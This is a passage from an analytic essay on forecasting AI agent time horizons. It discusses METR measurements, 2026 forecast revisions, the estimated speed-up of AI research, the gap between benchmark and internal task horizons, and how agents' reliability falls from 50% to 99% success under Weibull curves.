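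Early in 2026, forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted too little progress. In January, Cotra started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

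November's work-week figure, about 40 hours, is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and less than half of the March guess. The comparison is rough because Cotra was forecasting for tasks like those in the old suite, and the new suite is different. Cotra also thought agents could already do more than 100 hours of work on software tasks with an extremely precise specification, such as writing a compiler.

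The largest recent revision came from an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI progress, not from time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

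They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously gave a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their simpler methods extend trends such as AI's research judgment, the share of research tasks it automates and how much researchers say it helps them, and gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their more detailed model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

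Outsiders cannot easily assess the evidence behind this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times.

Faster research would shorten the calendar time for each doubling whichever account is right, so a shorter doubling time would not by itself show that longer tasks are getting easier to learn. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months already reflects any acceleration that occurred while companies were developing the models it is based on, so dividing it by 1.7 would count some of that speed-up twice.

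### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

A forecast that is accurate for METR's tasks can be far off for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks. METR had not measured all the recent models, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon from Google's for the same models.

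The leading models on September 1 had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam put this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies that in real research, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

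An extrapolation from an index is weaker evidence than a measured horizon, but other results support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

The internal data also suggest that success rates fall unusually slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put success at 46% on tasks of two to four hours, so the 50% horizon was probably around two hours. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would be a tenth of that. On METR's suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, and a constant hazard rate would make it about a third.

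Either a falling hazard rate or a few impossible tasks could produce such a curve. If an agent had a constant hazard rate but 15% of its tasks were impossible, perhaps because it lacked access to something it needed, its 80% horizon would be about a ninth of its 50% horizon. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts, because an agent with 15% impossible tasks could never reach 99% reliability on the full set, however short the tasks were. Better access or clearer instructions might help it more than a better model would.

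### From 50% reliability to 99%

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the level reported in November. With the Weibull curve, the longest task it can complete with probability p is

40 hours × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

where k is the shape. For p equal to 0.99, the fraction in brackets is about 0.0145. With k equal to 1, which means a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is 40 × 0.0145 = 0.58 hours, or 35 minutes. At a k of 0.6, it is only about 2 minutes.

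The table also gives the time until the agent could do a 40-hour task at each level of reliability, assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape.

| Reliability | Longest task now, constant hazard | Months until 40 hours | Longest task now, k = 0.6 | Months until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 | 6 hours | 10 |
| 95% | 3 hours | 14 | 31 minutes | 23 |
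| 99% | 35 minutes | 22 | 2 minutes | 37 |

Under a constant hazard rate, going from 35 minutes to 40 hours takes 6.1 doublings, or about 22 months. With a k of 0.6, it takes 10.2 doublings, or about 37 months. Starting from November 2026, agents would reach 40 hours in autumn 2028 in the first case and at the end of 2029 in the second.

By then, the 50% horizon would be far beyond any existing test. It would be about 2,800 hours (1.4 work years) under a constant hazard rate and about 46,000 hours (23 work years) at a k of 0.6. Whether growth can continue that far depends on how the cost of training changes with length and whether later doublings get easier.

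The assumption of a fixed shape is just as uncertain. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is reasonable, but failures on very short tasks may have different causes from failures on long ones. If the 50% horizon stayed at 40 hours while k rose from 0.6 to 1, the 99% horizon would rise from 2 minutes to 35, a gain that would take almost 15 months with k fixed. If k instead fell to 0.37, the value Hamilton estimated for people, the 99% horizon would be about a second and a half and would take about five years to reach 40 hours.

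The front-loaded account can imply a longer wait for reliable agents, even though it seems optimistic. If most of the risk comes early, agents that get past the start can go a long way, but many attempts fail even on short tasks. A steep curve is better for anyone who needs to depend on the result of every task.

A shallow curve is better for someone who can make many independent attempts at a task far beyond the horizon and recognize a good result.

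Checks can also make agents reliable sooner. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time reaches 99% with one retry, if a check catches every failure and the second attempt is independent of the first. At a k of 0.6, our 40-hour agent has a 90% horizon of about 1.7 hours. A check and one retry would therefore lengthen the tasks it can do with 99% reliability about fifty-fold, from 2 minutes to 1.7 hours. At the current pace of progress, the same gain would otherwise take about 20 months.

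How much of this gain is real depends on why the curve is shallow. A fresh attempt may well avoid a careless mistake at the start of a run, but it helps little if the agent keeps failing the same hard tasks. A forecaster should therefore not assume that retries will close the gap.

### What a forecast should state

A forecaster should first state the success rate a horizon refers to and the curve used to extrapolate to it. "A 40-hour horizon" could mean succeeding at 50% of 40-hour tasks or at 99% of them, and agents may reach the first level years before the second. Where data exist only near 50%, giving the 99% horizon as a range, such as 2 to 35 minutes, would be more honest than choosing one curve without saying so.

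The forecast should also name the type of task, since horizons differ more than tenfold between METR's suite and some companies' internal work. Even within OpenAI's research, success varied widely with the type of work. For a new kind of job, a small trial on real examples of different lengths would probably be more useful than a precise estimate from a benchmark of very different tasks.

A forecast for an agent with tests, backups and a supervising engineer does not apply to the same model without them. Forecasters should therefore list the available checks, how many failures they catch, and the time people spend on checking. An agent that finishes a 40-hour task but needs 10 hours of review saves at most 30 hours.

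The cost of failure determines which reliability level matters. If a success is worth V and a failure costs C, using the agent pays off when its chance of success is above

C / (V + C)

Suppose a success saves $2,000 of work, a failure wastes $100 of computing, and a cheap test can tell them apart. The agent is then worth using if it succeeds more than about 5% of the time. If a failure instead did $200,000 of damage, the agent would need to succeed more than 99% of the time. The same 40-hour agent could therefore be worth using for the first job but not the second, even if both take a person the same number of hours.
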